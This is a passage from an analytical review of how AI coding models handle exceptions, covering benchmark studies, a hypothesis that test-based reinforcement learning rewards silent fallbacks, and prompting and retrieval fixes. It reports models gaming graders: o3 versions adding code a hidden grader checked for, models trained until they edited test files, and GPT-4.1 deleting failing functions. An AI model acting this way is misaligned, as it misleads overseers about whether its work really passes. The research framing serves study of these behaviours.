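The published odds ratio and p-value for Claude and Gemini are consistent with only Claude's script having error handling on 29 prompts, only Gemini's on 26, and both on 6. If each model had added handling to prompts at random, at the same overall rates, both scripts would have had it on seven or eight. There is thus no sign that the two models recognised the same tasks as risky. Running each prompt several times would show whether either model adds handlers in response to the task or more or less at random.

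Two software developers also graded 90 of the scripts. Their agreement with each other and the judge was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.84. However, that figure covers all five things the judge assessed, and at the overall rate of 16%, only about 14 of the 90 scripts would have had error handling.

Uddin calls the wrong results in the table's last column "silent failures", but they are mistakes in the safety logic, not swallowed exceptions. For example, one scaffold calculation uses a safety factor of 2 where US rules require 4. The arithmetic works, so Python raises no exception and no handler could help.

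### A fallback that GPT-5 wrote

Whether a handler is any good is easier to judge from an example. Ran, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AppForge*, had 12 models and model settings write 101 complete Android apps from descriptions. They present a function by GPT-5 as a case of careful defensive programming. It opens the phone's settings page for an app that the user has chosen. In simplified form, it works like this:

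```java
try {
    openSettingsPage(chosenApp);
} catch (ActivityNotFoundException e) {
    try {
        openSettingsPage(thisApp);
    } catch (Exception ex) {
        showMessage("Unable to open Application Info");
    }
}
```

Android raises `ActivityNotFoundException` when no screen on the phone can handle a request. The outer handler catches that exception by name, which is good practice, and the user finally sees a message that the action failed. The middle step requests the same kind of page for the running app, so on a phone without such a page it fails for the same reason. If it succeeded, the user would see the wrong app's settings with no explanation. The function would be shorter and at least as good if the outer handler showed the message without a second attempt.

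One function isn't enough to tell how often GPT-5 writes code like this, and Ran and colleagues did not count handlers. They do claim that the models' Java code generally handles exceptions well, because every crash they found by fuzzing the apps came from native code (the compiled layer beneath Java) and not from a Java exception. But an app that swallows its exceptions also avoids Java crashes, so the result fits both careful handling and silent failure. Few of the apps worked. GPT-5 did best, with 18.8% of its apps passing all their tests after it had seen and corrected its compilation errors.

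GPT-4.1 instead responded to compilation errors by deleting the functions that caused them. Its average app shrank from 367 lines to 58. A linter would find few bad handlers in such an app because little code is left.

### Java code from five models

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) compared five models on 4,442 Java tasks in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*. They work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube, and checked the code with SonarQube's default set of about 550 Java rules.

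In Sabra and colleagues' breakdown of code smells, exception handling accounts for between 0.02% and 0.08% of each model's total, which is one to five smells per model and 14 out of 25,954 altogether. Yet they also describe generic exceptions as a frequent smell, and list the rule against throwing them among the top issues for three of the models. The two results differ because the classification in their appendix puts that rule under "design and framework best practices", a category with 12% to 22% of each model's smells, and has no category for exception-handling smells. The exception-handling percentages therefore leave out the most common exception fault in the study, and are too small to rank the models.

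The separate classification of bugs is more informative, with exception handling making up 11.6% to 16.8% of each model's bugs. The bug counts and rates below are approximate, calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Model | Tests passed | Lines written | Exception bugs | Per million lines | Per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 370,816 | 71 | 190 | 16 |
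| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 288,126 | 59 | 200 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 209,994 | 47 | 220 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 196,927 | 57 | 290 | 13 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 120,288 | 36 | 300 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the fewest exception bugs per line of code but the most per task. OpenCoder-8B, the smallest model, had the most per line and the fewest per task, because it wrote only a third as much code for the same tasks. Neither measure is clearly right. A team that wants a fixed set of features would care about bugs per task, but some of Claude Sonnet 4's extra code may add useful functionality that the shorter solutions lack.

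Sabra and colleagues conclude that a model's test results don't predict the quality of its code. But the models rank in the same order by tests passed, by exception bugs per line, and by SonarQube issues of all kinds per line. Their conclusion relies partly on the number of issues per passing task, which they calculate by dividing all issues, including those in failed solutions, by the estimated number of passing tasks.

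The bug category is also narrow. Its rules cover faults such as ignoring a thread's interrupt signal, or throwing an exception from a `finally` block, which Java runs whether or not the `try` block failed. A handler that catches every exception and returns null would not count.

### Why the Python share is so much higher

In the AI-written commits that Liu and colleagues studied, broad catches alone were 14.9% of the Python issues, roughly 200 to 700 times the share of exception-handling smells in Sabra and colleagues' Java study. Most of that gap comes from differences in the rules used to detect issues. SonarQube's Java rule on broad catches is narrower than Pylint's, and Sabra and colleagues don't list it in their categories. Kashif and colleagues, who also used SonarQube, put 10.4% of issues under exception handling, but their category included throwing overly general exceptions, which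 Sabra and colleagues counted as a design problem.

Java's compile-time check on exceptions, which Python and C# lack, would also lower the Java figure. But de Pádua and Shang found only about a fourfold difference between Java and C#, far too small to explain the gap. The tasks probably matter as well. Some of the Java problems are short exercises that open no files and make no network calls, so they have few exceptions to catch.

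The difference in denominators has a smaller effect. One share is of code smells and the other of all issues, but smells were around 90% of all issues in both studies. Frequent warnings of other kinds can still lower a share. Removing OpenCoder-8B's 661 warnings for empty classes or methods, for example, would raise every other smell's share of its total by more than a fifth.

### Models from 2026

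For models released in 2026, the only separate figures for exception handling seem to come from Sonar's own evaluations, which cover only Java and do not appear to be peer-reviewed. In *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, Sarkar reports 54 exception-handling bugs per million lines over ten runs of GPT-5.5 on a 4,444-task version of the benchmark. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar later reran GPT-5.5 alongside two newer models and found rates of 53 for GPT-5.5 and 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates correspond to about 37 and 39 bugs, so the two models are effectively tied.

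Both rates are far below the 190 to 300 found for the models that Sabra and colleagues tested. Per task, however, GPT-5.5 and Sol had eight or nine exception bugs for every 1,000 tasks, about the same as OpenCoder-8B. GPT-5.5 wrote nearly six times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B, so a similar number of bugs was spread over much more code. Sonar may also have changed its rules or categories between the evaluations, so comparisons between them are rough.

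Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar also report a security category for inadequate handling of input and output errors. GPT-5.5 had 21 findings per million lines, GPT-5.6 Terra had 23 and Sol had 32. In total, Sol had about 24 findings and GPT-5.5 had 15. With one run of each model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Sonar's results for five slightly older models don't report exception problems separately. In *New data on code quality*, Sarkar gives violations of design best practices, the category that included generic exceptions in the 2025 study. They ranged from 1,840 per million lines for GPT-5.1 High to 4,316 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonar kept the same classification, these rates are upper limits on how often each model threw a generic exception, but they can't show which model did so most, because the category also contains unrelated rules.

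### Coding tools on real projects

Programmers mostly use models through coding tools. Liu and colleagues break down their results by tool, and their figures cover every kind of issue, from broad catches to unused variables.

| Tool | Commits | Commits that introduced an issue | Issues introduced per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
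| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |

Gemini's commits were the most likely to introduce an issue, but Claude's introduced the most issues per commit. The two measures differ because issues cluster in a few commits. Copilot and Claude commits that introduced any issues introduced about 17 on average, compared with nine or ten for Gemini and Devin. The published percentages of commits that introduced an issue may be slightly off. Weighted by each tool's number of commits, they imply an overall rate of 9.9%, but the published rate is 9.1%.

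Liu and colleagues don't break down broad catches by tool, so the table can't show which tool handles exceptions worst. A tool's overall rate is a poor substitute because their count of broad catches covers only Python. A tool used mainly for TypeScript would have few of them however badly it handled errors.

They also caution that the differences may reflect how people use the tools. Other research on pull requests supports this. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests were fixes, a larger share than for the other agents. A fix often changes a few lines of existing code, so it leaves less room for new handlers than a new feature does. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Copilot's and Devin's pull requests contained the most commits on average. Claude's and Devin's tended to touch more files than human ones,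 while Copilot's and Cursor's touched fewer.

Splitting the same work into more commits lowers a tool's issues per commit, even if the finished code is equally bad. Copilot and Devin, which split their work the most, also had the fewest issues per commit.

A tool can also run on more than one model. The Claude row combines Claude Code with several versions of the underlying model, and Cursor lets its users choose among models from different companies. To separate the effect of a tool from that of its model, researchers can run one model in two tools on the same tasks. Ran and colleagues did this with the model Qwen3-Coder. It built working versions of 6.93% of the Android apps both in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler tool, although 76% of its apps compiled in Claude Code and 88% in mini-SWE-agent. Ran and colleagues did not compare the error handling in the two sets of apps.

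## Testing whether reinforcement learning made broad handlers more common

Comparing finished models can show that one writes more exception handlers than another, but not which stage of training caused the difference. Many programmers blame reinforcement learning. A test of that claim must specify the kind of reinforcement learning and the fault it should produce, and compare the same model's code before and after that training.

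### Two explanations

Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X that he didn't know what AI companies were doing to models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He called exceptions a normal part of healthy development and jokingly asked for better rewards when they occur. In a follow-up post, he showed an AI agent's division function. Judging by the replies, the function was full of checks and contained the message "Division succeeded without known trauma", so he or the model was probably exaggerating for effect.

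The first post received nearly 6,900 likes, which suggests that many programmers recognized the behavior, but it contains no counts and no comparison with earlier models. People who replied also disagreed about the trend. One described recent models that insert fake values so that a function can never fail, while another praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions.

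Karpathy's complaint is mainly about over-defensive handling. A function that tests for six nearly impossible inputs one at a time may contain no broad catches, so a linter's count of broad catches would not include it. Any test of his claim has to count all handlers, and ideally input checks too.

In his "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis", Parris blames a different kind of feedback, human judgments. People give very low ratings to a program that crashes, but are much more lenient with one that returns a wrong or incomplete result. Over many rounds of training, he argues, this difference pushes models towards code that appears to work. He expects swallowed exceptions, broad catches, undisclosed fallbacks, and tests that cover only the case where nothing goes wrong. He also mentions scripts that score well by running to completion in a simple sandbox (an isolated environment for running code),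 but in his account human raters still give the score.

The two explanations overlap, because tuning on human preferences often uses reinforcement learning too, and Karpathy doesn't specify which kind he means. But a human rater who reads the code may reward a handler that never runs, while an automatic test can't, because its result depends only on what the code does. If models do guard against failures that almost never happen, human preferences explain that more directly than tests do.

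Parris found a higher rate of suppressed exceptions in AI-written files, but that result can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training. The agents that wrote those files had probably been through both, and the comparison doesn't include a version of the same model that had been through only one.

### What a test can reward

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, includes reinforcement learning experiments whose reward comes from running the code against test cases. Such a reward could favor a broad handler, as the following example shows.

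Suppose a model writes `load_timeout` many times during training and sometimes misspells `settings` as `setings`. The only test uses a settings file that sets the timeout to 30.

1. An attempt with the typing mistake and no handler raises a `NameError`. The test fails and the reward is 0.
2. An attempt with the same mistake and the silent fallback returns 30. This happens to be the expected answer, so the test passes and the reward is 1.
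3. Training makes the choices in the rewarded attempt more likely, including the line `except Exception:`.
4. In attempts without the mistake, the versions with and without the fallback both pass. They receive the same reward, so nothing pushes the handler back out.

The effect depends on weak tests. A second test with a timeout of 5 would remove the advantage, because the fallback would return 30 and fail.

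Adding a broad handler that returns a fallback value changes the pass rate by *p*(*q* − *e*), where *p* is the share of attempts in which the code raises an exception during testing, *q* is the share of those cases in which the fallback would pass, and *e* is the share in which the test requires the exception. With invented values of 2% for *p*, 30% for *q* and 5% for *e*, the handler raises the pass rate by 0.5 percentage points, or five extra passes in every 1,000 attempts. That advantage is small, but the reward does not penalize the handler. If *e* were greater than *q*, the handler would lower the pass rate and training would discourage it.

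In the same formula, *p* is zero for a failure that never occurs during testing, so the handler adds no reward. This is a weakness in the explanation, because tests alone don't directly reward a model for guarding against nearly impossible failures. Such handlers could still become more common if the model learned a general habit of writing them from tasks where they raised the reward and carried it over to tasks where they didn't. This claim about generalisation needs its own evidence.

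Selection for code that runs can also begin before reinforcement learning. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that tuning on instruction data without feedback from running the code gave modest gains on one benchmark and consistently poor results on another that has additional tests. This gives developers good reason to tune on examples they have run. If they keep the examples that finish without an error, some of those may have finished only because a handler swallowed the exception.

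### Writing code for the grader

A handler can become more common during reinforcement learning simply because attempts containing it pass more often. A model might also learn to work out what the grader wants and write code to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The researchers come from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. OpenAI gave them access to unreleased versions of its o3 model from different points in training.

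They give several examples of models that reason about their graders. In one, a version of o3 added unrelated text-processing code because a hidden grading file checked for it. They also cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8, in which versions from early in training speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output. Developers have an interest in making their models look good, so an unflattering report like this is more credible. None of these examples is about exception handling, though, and Højmark and colleagues picked the o3 transcripts for their clarity.

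Their main experiment covers three choices of Python style: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and defensive or fail-fast error handling. Defensive code uses `try` and `except` to catch specific exceptions and return a fallback. Fail-fast code uses `assert` or raises an exception without catching it.

To test whether a model followed the grader, the researchers made two copies of it and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader favored defensive code and another authority favored fail-fast code. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The other authority was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks.

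The researchers recorded whether each response was defensive. If *R*₁ is the share of defensive responses when the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ is the share when the grader prefers fail-fast code, the measure is

ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)).

A positive value means that the model agreed with the grader. The measure uses log odds instead of subtracting percentages so that it stays comparable between features that are already very common and features that are not.

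They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at the latest checkpoint than at the earliest. For each of the three rivals, the researchers estimated a probability of 1.000 that the gap between it and the grader had grown. Gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader changed much less.

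The o3 result averages the three style choices, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from error handling. Error handling probably contributed, because the three choices mostly changed together in the other models the team examined.

A larger gap also doesn't mean more handlers. The table shows two invented models with the same gap.

| | Defensive when the grader prefers it | Defensive when the grader prefers fail-fast | Gap | Average share |
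|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 1.79 | 40% |
| Model B | 80% | 40% | 1.79 | 60% |

Model B writes more handlers than Model A but is no more sensitive to the grader's preference. A reward-seeking model would write fewer handlers if it had learned that graders prefer code that fails fast. The experiment measures how far a model would follow the grader's preference, but it doesn't measure what the model assumes that preference is without invented documents.

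The team had also trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the company's leadership, which its documents described as favoring `try` and `except`. In one response, the model had to replace the word "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences, which takes one line of Python. Its reasoning laid out a plan to validate the input, put each layer of the work in its own `try` block, and use a fallback for any remaining exceptions. Karpathy mocked this kind of code. The researchers trained this version on example responses, without reinforcement learning, so over-defensive code can arise without a test reward.

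### How common were the handlers themselves?

The most direct evidence about reinforcement learning comes from a side check. Before showing the o3 checkpoints any invented documents, Højmark and colleagues measured how often each one wrote `try` and `except` on 100 short Python tasks. They describe the rates as similarly close to the end of the scale at all four checkpoints, without reaching 0% or 100%. That description would not fit a large change during the run, so the check does not support the idea that continued reinforcement learning made o3 much more likely to use handlers.

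It is also weak evidence against the idea. The earliest checkpoint came from within the run, so it may already have acquired the habit. Each response is scored yes or no, so one with ten handlers counts the same as one with a single handler, and rates near the end of the scale have little room to move further in that direction. The tasks were simple, such as returning the names of all users with a particular role, and involved few operations that could fail. The measure also does not separate broad catches from specific ones.

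Two other models in the study had unusually strong training on tests. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, using reinforcement learning with unit tests until both learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the trained versions followed the grader's supposed preference on defensive code more closely than the original models did. For list comprehensions, the average difference between the opposite sets of documents rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

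In a longer task, Kimi K2.5 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then write Python code. Both the original model and the cheating version almost never used `try` and `except`, whatever the documents said about graders, even though training on tests had taught the cheating version to tamper with them. This is one task and one model, and the researchers measured it after the additional training on documents, but it shows that learning to get a test reward doesn't always produce code full of handlers.

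### Why a trend across releases is not enough

Another approach is to look for a rise in broad handlers from older to newer models. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) conclude in *AI-Generated Smells* that more capable models write more bloated code, which might seem to be evidence of such a rise. They gave five models 90 programming-contest problems and checked the solutions with PyExamine, a static analysis tool for Python. The tool flagged 11 functions as too long in the solutions from the largest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, and one in a sample of human solutions. When the prompt included coding standards and an example, the count rose to 13 for Qwen3-Coder and from five to eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

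None of the code smells the study reports concerns exception handling. The models come from different companies and range from 16 billion to 480 billion parameters. Because they aren't successive versions of one model, the study can't show a trend over time or attribute one to reinforcement learning. Its most relevant evidence is a manual inspection of failed solutions, in which the larger models had written long passages of logic for edge cases. Some of that logic could be defensive checks, but solving a contest problem correctly also requires handling edge cases.

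Zhu and colleagues also had a team of AI agents build 20 complete Python projects. Projects with more lines tended to have more architectural flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. This does not establish the researchers' proposed law that quality falls as volume grows, because they compared total lines with total flaws. A larger project would have more flaws even if every line were equally good. A count of handlers would have the same problem, so measuring a trend requires a rate.

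Comparing successive model releases gives no clear answer. In the Java study by Sabra and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's code had slightly fewer exception bugs per line than that of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more per task. Neither figure includes broad catches.

Even a clear rise in broad catches would have several possible causes, because developers change many things between releases:

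- **Training data.** Newer collections of public code contain more AI-written code, so a model may learn handlers that earlier models wrote.
- **Prompts.** A coding tool sends the model standing instructions along with each request. OpenAI, for example, has a prompt rule against broad catches, and adding such a rule could lower the count without any change in training.
- **Tools.** A model that can run its code sees the exception and can repair the cause. One that can't may add a handler as insurance.
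- **Task length.** Longer tasks may involve more files and network calls, and so more handlers, with no change in the model's habits. One reply to Karpathy blamed the race to keep agents running for as long as possible.

The amount of reinforcement learning also changes from release to release, but outsiders rarely know by how much. Any of these changes could cause a rise in broad handlers, and several usually happen at once.

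### Comparing checkpoints of one model

A better test would compare checkpoints of a single model. The base checkpoint has only had pretraining. The instruction-tuned checkpoint has also learned from example requests and good answers, and often from human preferences. A third checkpoint has had reinforcement learning on tests. All three share the same pretraining, so a difference between them must come from a later stage. Researchers would give each one the same tasks, then measure how many handlers it writes per 1,000 lines and what share of them are broad.

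Each explanation predicts a different pattern for the rate of broad handlers.

| Main source of the handlers | Base | Instruction-tuned | After reinforcement learning on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code in pretraining | high | about the same | about the same |
| Examples or human preferences | low | higher | about the same |
| Reward from tests | low | low | higher |

Broad handlers could have become more common at each step of training. Testing Parris's hypothesis would also require a checkpoint from just before the tuning on human preferences, since the instruction-tuned version combines two kinds of training.

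*ACECODER* (2025) generates test cases automatically and uses them to train coding models. It applied reinforcement learning to three models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Comparing that base model with the trained one would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because no instruction tuning took place in between. The published results cover how many problems the models solve, but anyone with the saved models could have them write code again and count the broad handlers.

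*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The base models solved more problems that their tuned versions missed when filling a gap in existing code, but the tuned versions had the advantage when completing a function or class. A single prompt format could therefore favor one checkpoint. A fair test would use at least two formats and avoid chat-style requests for the base model, which has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions.

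In the same research, a manual check of 50 failed answers per model found extra or redundant code in 2% of those from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 4% of those from the tuned one. If both percentages are out of 50, the count rose only from one answer to two, which is too small a difference to show that tuning had an effect.

### What to count, and on which tasks

The tasks must include operations that can fail, such as reading files and calling a server, which rules out most contest problems. Some tasks should also be set inside an existing project.

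The checkpoints will differ in how many tasks they solve, and a model that fails early may write little code. Results from all answers would therefore mix changes in exception handling with changes in ability, so researchers should also report the handlers separately for the tasks that every checkpoint solved. They still need the results from all answers, because the solved tasks alone would miss a model that uses handlers to make failing code appear to work.

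The decoding method also affects the comparison. *ACECODER* mostly used greedy decoding in its evaluations, which means always picking the most likely next token. Suppose one checkpoint is 45% likely to start a `try` block at some point in a function, and the next is 55% likely to. With greedy decoding, the first might never write the block and the second might always write it, so a modest shift would look like a complete reversal. A shift from 10% to 40% might not appear at all. Sampling answers according to the model's probabilities would show both shifts at their true size.

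### How many files the test needs

Suppose 10% of the base model's files contain a broad handler, and researchers want to detect a rise to 15% after reinforcement learning. Under the usual standard, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (in either direction) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The approximate number of files needed from each checkpoint is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

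The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the two percentages would vary randomly. The last term is the square of the difference between them, so detecting a small difference takes a very large sample.

| Share of files with a broad handler | Files needed per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10% rising to 25% | about 100 |
| 10% rising to 20% | about 200 |
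| 10% rising to 15% | about 680 |
| 10% rising to 12% | about 3,800 |

A set of 90 problems, like the one that Zhu and colleagues used, would be slightly too small even for the first row.

The files also have to be independent, and multiple answers to the same task are not. If a task involves a network call, for example, most answers to it will have a handler. Suppose researchers collect ten answers to each of 100 tasks, and answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,000 files are then equivalent to about 270 independent ones, which is 1,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3. One answer to each of 680 different tasks would be much more informative. Giving every checkpoint the same tasks can reduce the number of files needed, because researchers can compare the answers task by task.

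### Separating the reward from the rest of the training

If broad handlers rose sharply between the instruction-tuned and final checkpoints, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause, but it wouldn't be clear which part of it, because that stage changes the mix of tasks, the length of the answers and the amount of training as well as the reward. To test the reward, researchers could start two training runs from the same checkpoint with the same tasks. One run would use ordinary tests, and the other would include some tests that require the code to raise a particular exception, which increases *e* in the formula above. If ordinary tests cause the broad handlers, the second run should produce fewer silent fallbacks. Automatic test generation, as in *ACECODER*, would make the extra tests easier to write.

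Each version would need several training runs, because training involves chance. Højmark and colleagues repeated one of their document-training runs five times on a smaller model, changing only the random choice of documents. The share of responses using list comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%, even though any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. Some of that spread comes from scoring only 200 to 245 responses per run. But it is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 15%, so a single pair of training runs could show or hide such a rise by chance.

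## Getting models to handle errors better

Only the companies that train models can change the training reward, so everyone else has to change what the model receives or correct what it writes. The simplest approach is to add a one-sentence instruction to the prompt. More elaborate methods give the model information about exceptions and the surrounding project, or ask the programmer to specify each failure with a test.

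### Forbidding broad catches

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, for people who build tools on the company's coding models, recommends a prompt that forbids broad catches, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", a term that fits the handler in `save_timeout` that returned `True` when the disk was full. It also forbids returning early on invalid input without logging it or notifying someone in the project's usual way. OpenAI repeated these rules in a later guide, *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*.

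OpenAI recommends this error-handling rule but publishes no comparison of results with and without it. It reports that it tuned the prompt on internal tests of correctness, completeness, quality, tool use and readiness to act. The rule's inclusion is weak evidence that the models needed it.

If taken literally, the rule also bans the broad catch in the server loop, where it is correct. The same prompt also instructs the model to follow a project's existing patterns, which conflicts with the rule in a project full of silent fallbacks. A team can settle such cases in an AGENTS.md file, which OpenAI's command-line coding tool reads automatically. Instructions in a subfolder override more general ones, so the team could permit broad catches only in the folder that holds the server's main loop.

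Ren and colleagues' test of an instruction about exceptions is still the most direct. Their extra sentence reduced incomplete handling but increased the abuse of `try` and `catch`. OpenAI's rule discourages broad catches, so a test of it would need to check whether missing error paths became more common as broad catches became rarer.

### Five prompts, 5,670 solutions

Dong's (2025) master's thesis at Saarland University, *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM*, tested more general instructions. Dong gave each of three open models (Phi-3-mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B) 378 Python tasks with five different prompts. The tasks came from CoderEval and from BigCodeBench-Hard, which has harder tasks that use several libraries. Dong ran Pylint and Bandit, a security checker, on the solutions, leaving out rules such as those on naming and documentation.

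None of the five prompts mentioned exceptions. The table shows the average number of warnings per solution for Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest model.

| Prompt | CoderEval | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| Request for clean code without code smells | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Request to act as a software quality expert | 1.52 | 1.95 |
| Clean code, reasoning step by step | 1.09 | 1.76 |
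| Self-critique: write, look for smells, rewrite | 1.60 | 2.61 |

Only two of the differences from the plain request were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking for clean code helped Qwen2.5-Coder on CoderEval, and self-critique hurt it on BigCodeBench-Hard. Self-critique did worse than the plain request in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, though Dong describes it as worse in all of them. The exception was Qwen2.5-Coder on CoderEval, which had slightly fewer warnings with self-critique.

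The results don't show whether faults in handlers fell, because Dong doesn't report broad or bare catches for each prompt. These catches were not very common to begin with. Neither was among the ten most frequent warnings for the plain request, and the tenth occurred 67 times in about 1,100 solutions, so there were at most about six broad catches per 100 solutions. The significant improvement came largely from formatting. Qwen2.5-Coder's warnings about bad indentation fell from 87 to zero, more than half of the total reduction.

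Self-critique did change how Qwen2.5-Coder handled exceptions. On BigCodeBench-Hard, warnings about a new exception without a link to the original rose from 7 to 48. A handler has to raise something to trigger this warning, so the model was adding handlers that report failures, not silent ones. One of Dong's examples fetches a file from a server. The first version was a short function, and the model's own review turned it into something like this:

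```python
try:
    reply = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
    return parse(reply.text)
except requests.exceptions.Timeout as e:
    raise Exception(f"Request timed out: {e}")
except Exception as e:
    raise Exception(f"Could not parse reply: {e}")
```

The full version has five handlers around the request and a sixth for a missing library. The time limit is an improvement, since the three models left it out of network requests about twice as often as the human solutions did. But the handlers mostly make the code worse. In the first version, a failed connection reached the caller as a `ConnectionError`. In the full version, every request failure reaches the caller as a plain `Exception`, so a caller that should retry only after a timeout has to check the error message. The last handler would also report a misspelled variable as a parsing error.

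Pylint's broad-catch rule would not flag the function, because each handler raises an exception. Its rule about missing links would flag all six handlers, so seven functions like this one could account for the entire rise from 7 to 48.

### Supplying facts about exceptions

A model may write a poor handler because it doesn't know which exceptions a call can raise. In KPC, a method built by Ren and colleagues, the model writes a program, checks it against the exceptions listed in the API documentation, and rewrites it until it handles them all. Seeker, published in 2024, divides the work among five agents, each a model with its own role, such as detecting fragile code or writing the handler. Seeker also draws on a curated collection of knowledge about exceptions.

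KPC and Seeker now serve mainly as baselines for newer methods such as CatchAll, which Tao and colleagues designed for code inside a larger project. Before handling any request, CatchAll collects `try` blocks from public Android projects and records which exception types developers caught around each call. It then writes a handler in four steps:

1. It follows the calls in the new code through the project's other files, to find where an exception might start.
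2. It looks up the exception types recorded for those calls and asks a model to choose the likeliest.
3. It retrieves the 20 most similar `try` blocks written by other developers, and the model condenses them into a template.
4. The model fills in the template to fit the new code.

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of handlers from Android apps written in Java. For the first set, of 1,000 handlers, they checked whether the generated handler matched the developer's. For the second, of 100 handlers from four apps, they put the generated handler into the app and ran tests that trigger the exception. The table shows the results when every method used GPT-4o. RepoCoder is a general code completion method that retrieves related code from the same project.

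| Method | Handlers that passed the tests | Same exception type as the developer | Agreement with the developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 13 of 100 | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| KPC | 9 of 100 | 41.1% | 18.2% |
| Seeker | 15 of 100 | 34.8% | 43.3% |
| RepoCoder | 25 of 100 | 40.2% | 48.0% |
| CatchAll | 29 of 100 | 53.6% | 60.1% |

KPC and Seeker did not beat plain prompting by more than chance could explain. CatchAll passed 16 more cases than plain prompting, which is too many to attribute to chance, but only four more than RepoCoder. Even if CatchAll solved every case that RepoCoder did plus four more, two equally good methods would produce a result that one-sided about one time in eight. CatchAll's lead in choosing the same exception type as the developer is more convincing because it comes from 1,000 cases.

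The record of which calls raise which exceptions contributed most to CatchAll's results. Without it, CatchAll passed 9 cases, fewer than plain prompting did. It passed 23 without the call trace and 21 with raw examples in place of the template.

### When the developer's handler is the answer key

All these scores treat the developer's handler as correct. Tao and colleagues measured agreement with it by labelling what each handler does, such as logging, retrying, returning or rethrowing, then dividing the number of actions the two handlers share by the number of different actions in both. If the developer's handler logs the exception and returns a default value, a generated handler that logs the exception and rethrows it scores 1/3, because the two share one of three actions, even though the generated handler may be the better choice.

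Tao and colleagues found that KPC rethrows whatever it catches, which helps to explain its low score. Its results were identical when they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, as expected of a method that always rethrows. So its 18.2% agreement score probably reflects how often these Android developers rethrow exceptions, and isn't evidence that KPC hides failures.

The scores for exception types have a similar problem. With plain prompting, GPT-4o chose the same type as the developer in 39.2% of cases. Tao and colleagues also report that this score rises to 40.4% if parents of the developer's type count as correct, and to 55.1% if more specific types count instead. GPT-4o therefore chose a narrower type than the developer in about 16% of cases and a broader one in about 1%. If a developer wrote `catch (Exception e)` around code that opens a file and the model wrote `catch (FileNotFoundException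 e)`, the answer would be wrong under the main measure. The narrower catch isn't always better, since it may miss other failures.

Tao and colleagues' success story is debatable for the same reason. In the WordPress app for Android, a chain of four methods reads text from the editor, and the last one fails if the text field is null. CatchAll correctly predicted that the developer had caught `RuntimeException`, and its handler obtained the text another way. For a text editor, that is probably better than a crash. But `RuntimeException` also covers most programming mistakes, so the handler could hide a bug anywhere in the chain. CatchAll learned to write such handlers from other developers' code, including their broad catches.

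The tests may also overstate how much CatchAll helps. Tao and colleagues drew the 1,000 test cases at random from 120,000 handlers in 3,200 projects and kept the rest as examples for CatchAll to retrieve. The average project has about 37 handlers, so CatchAll could often find others from the same project. That is realistic for an established project, but the gain might be smaller in a new one.

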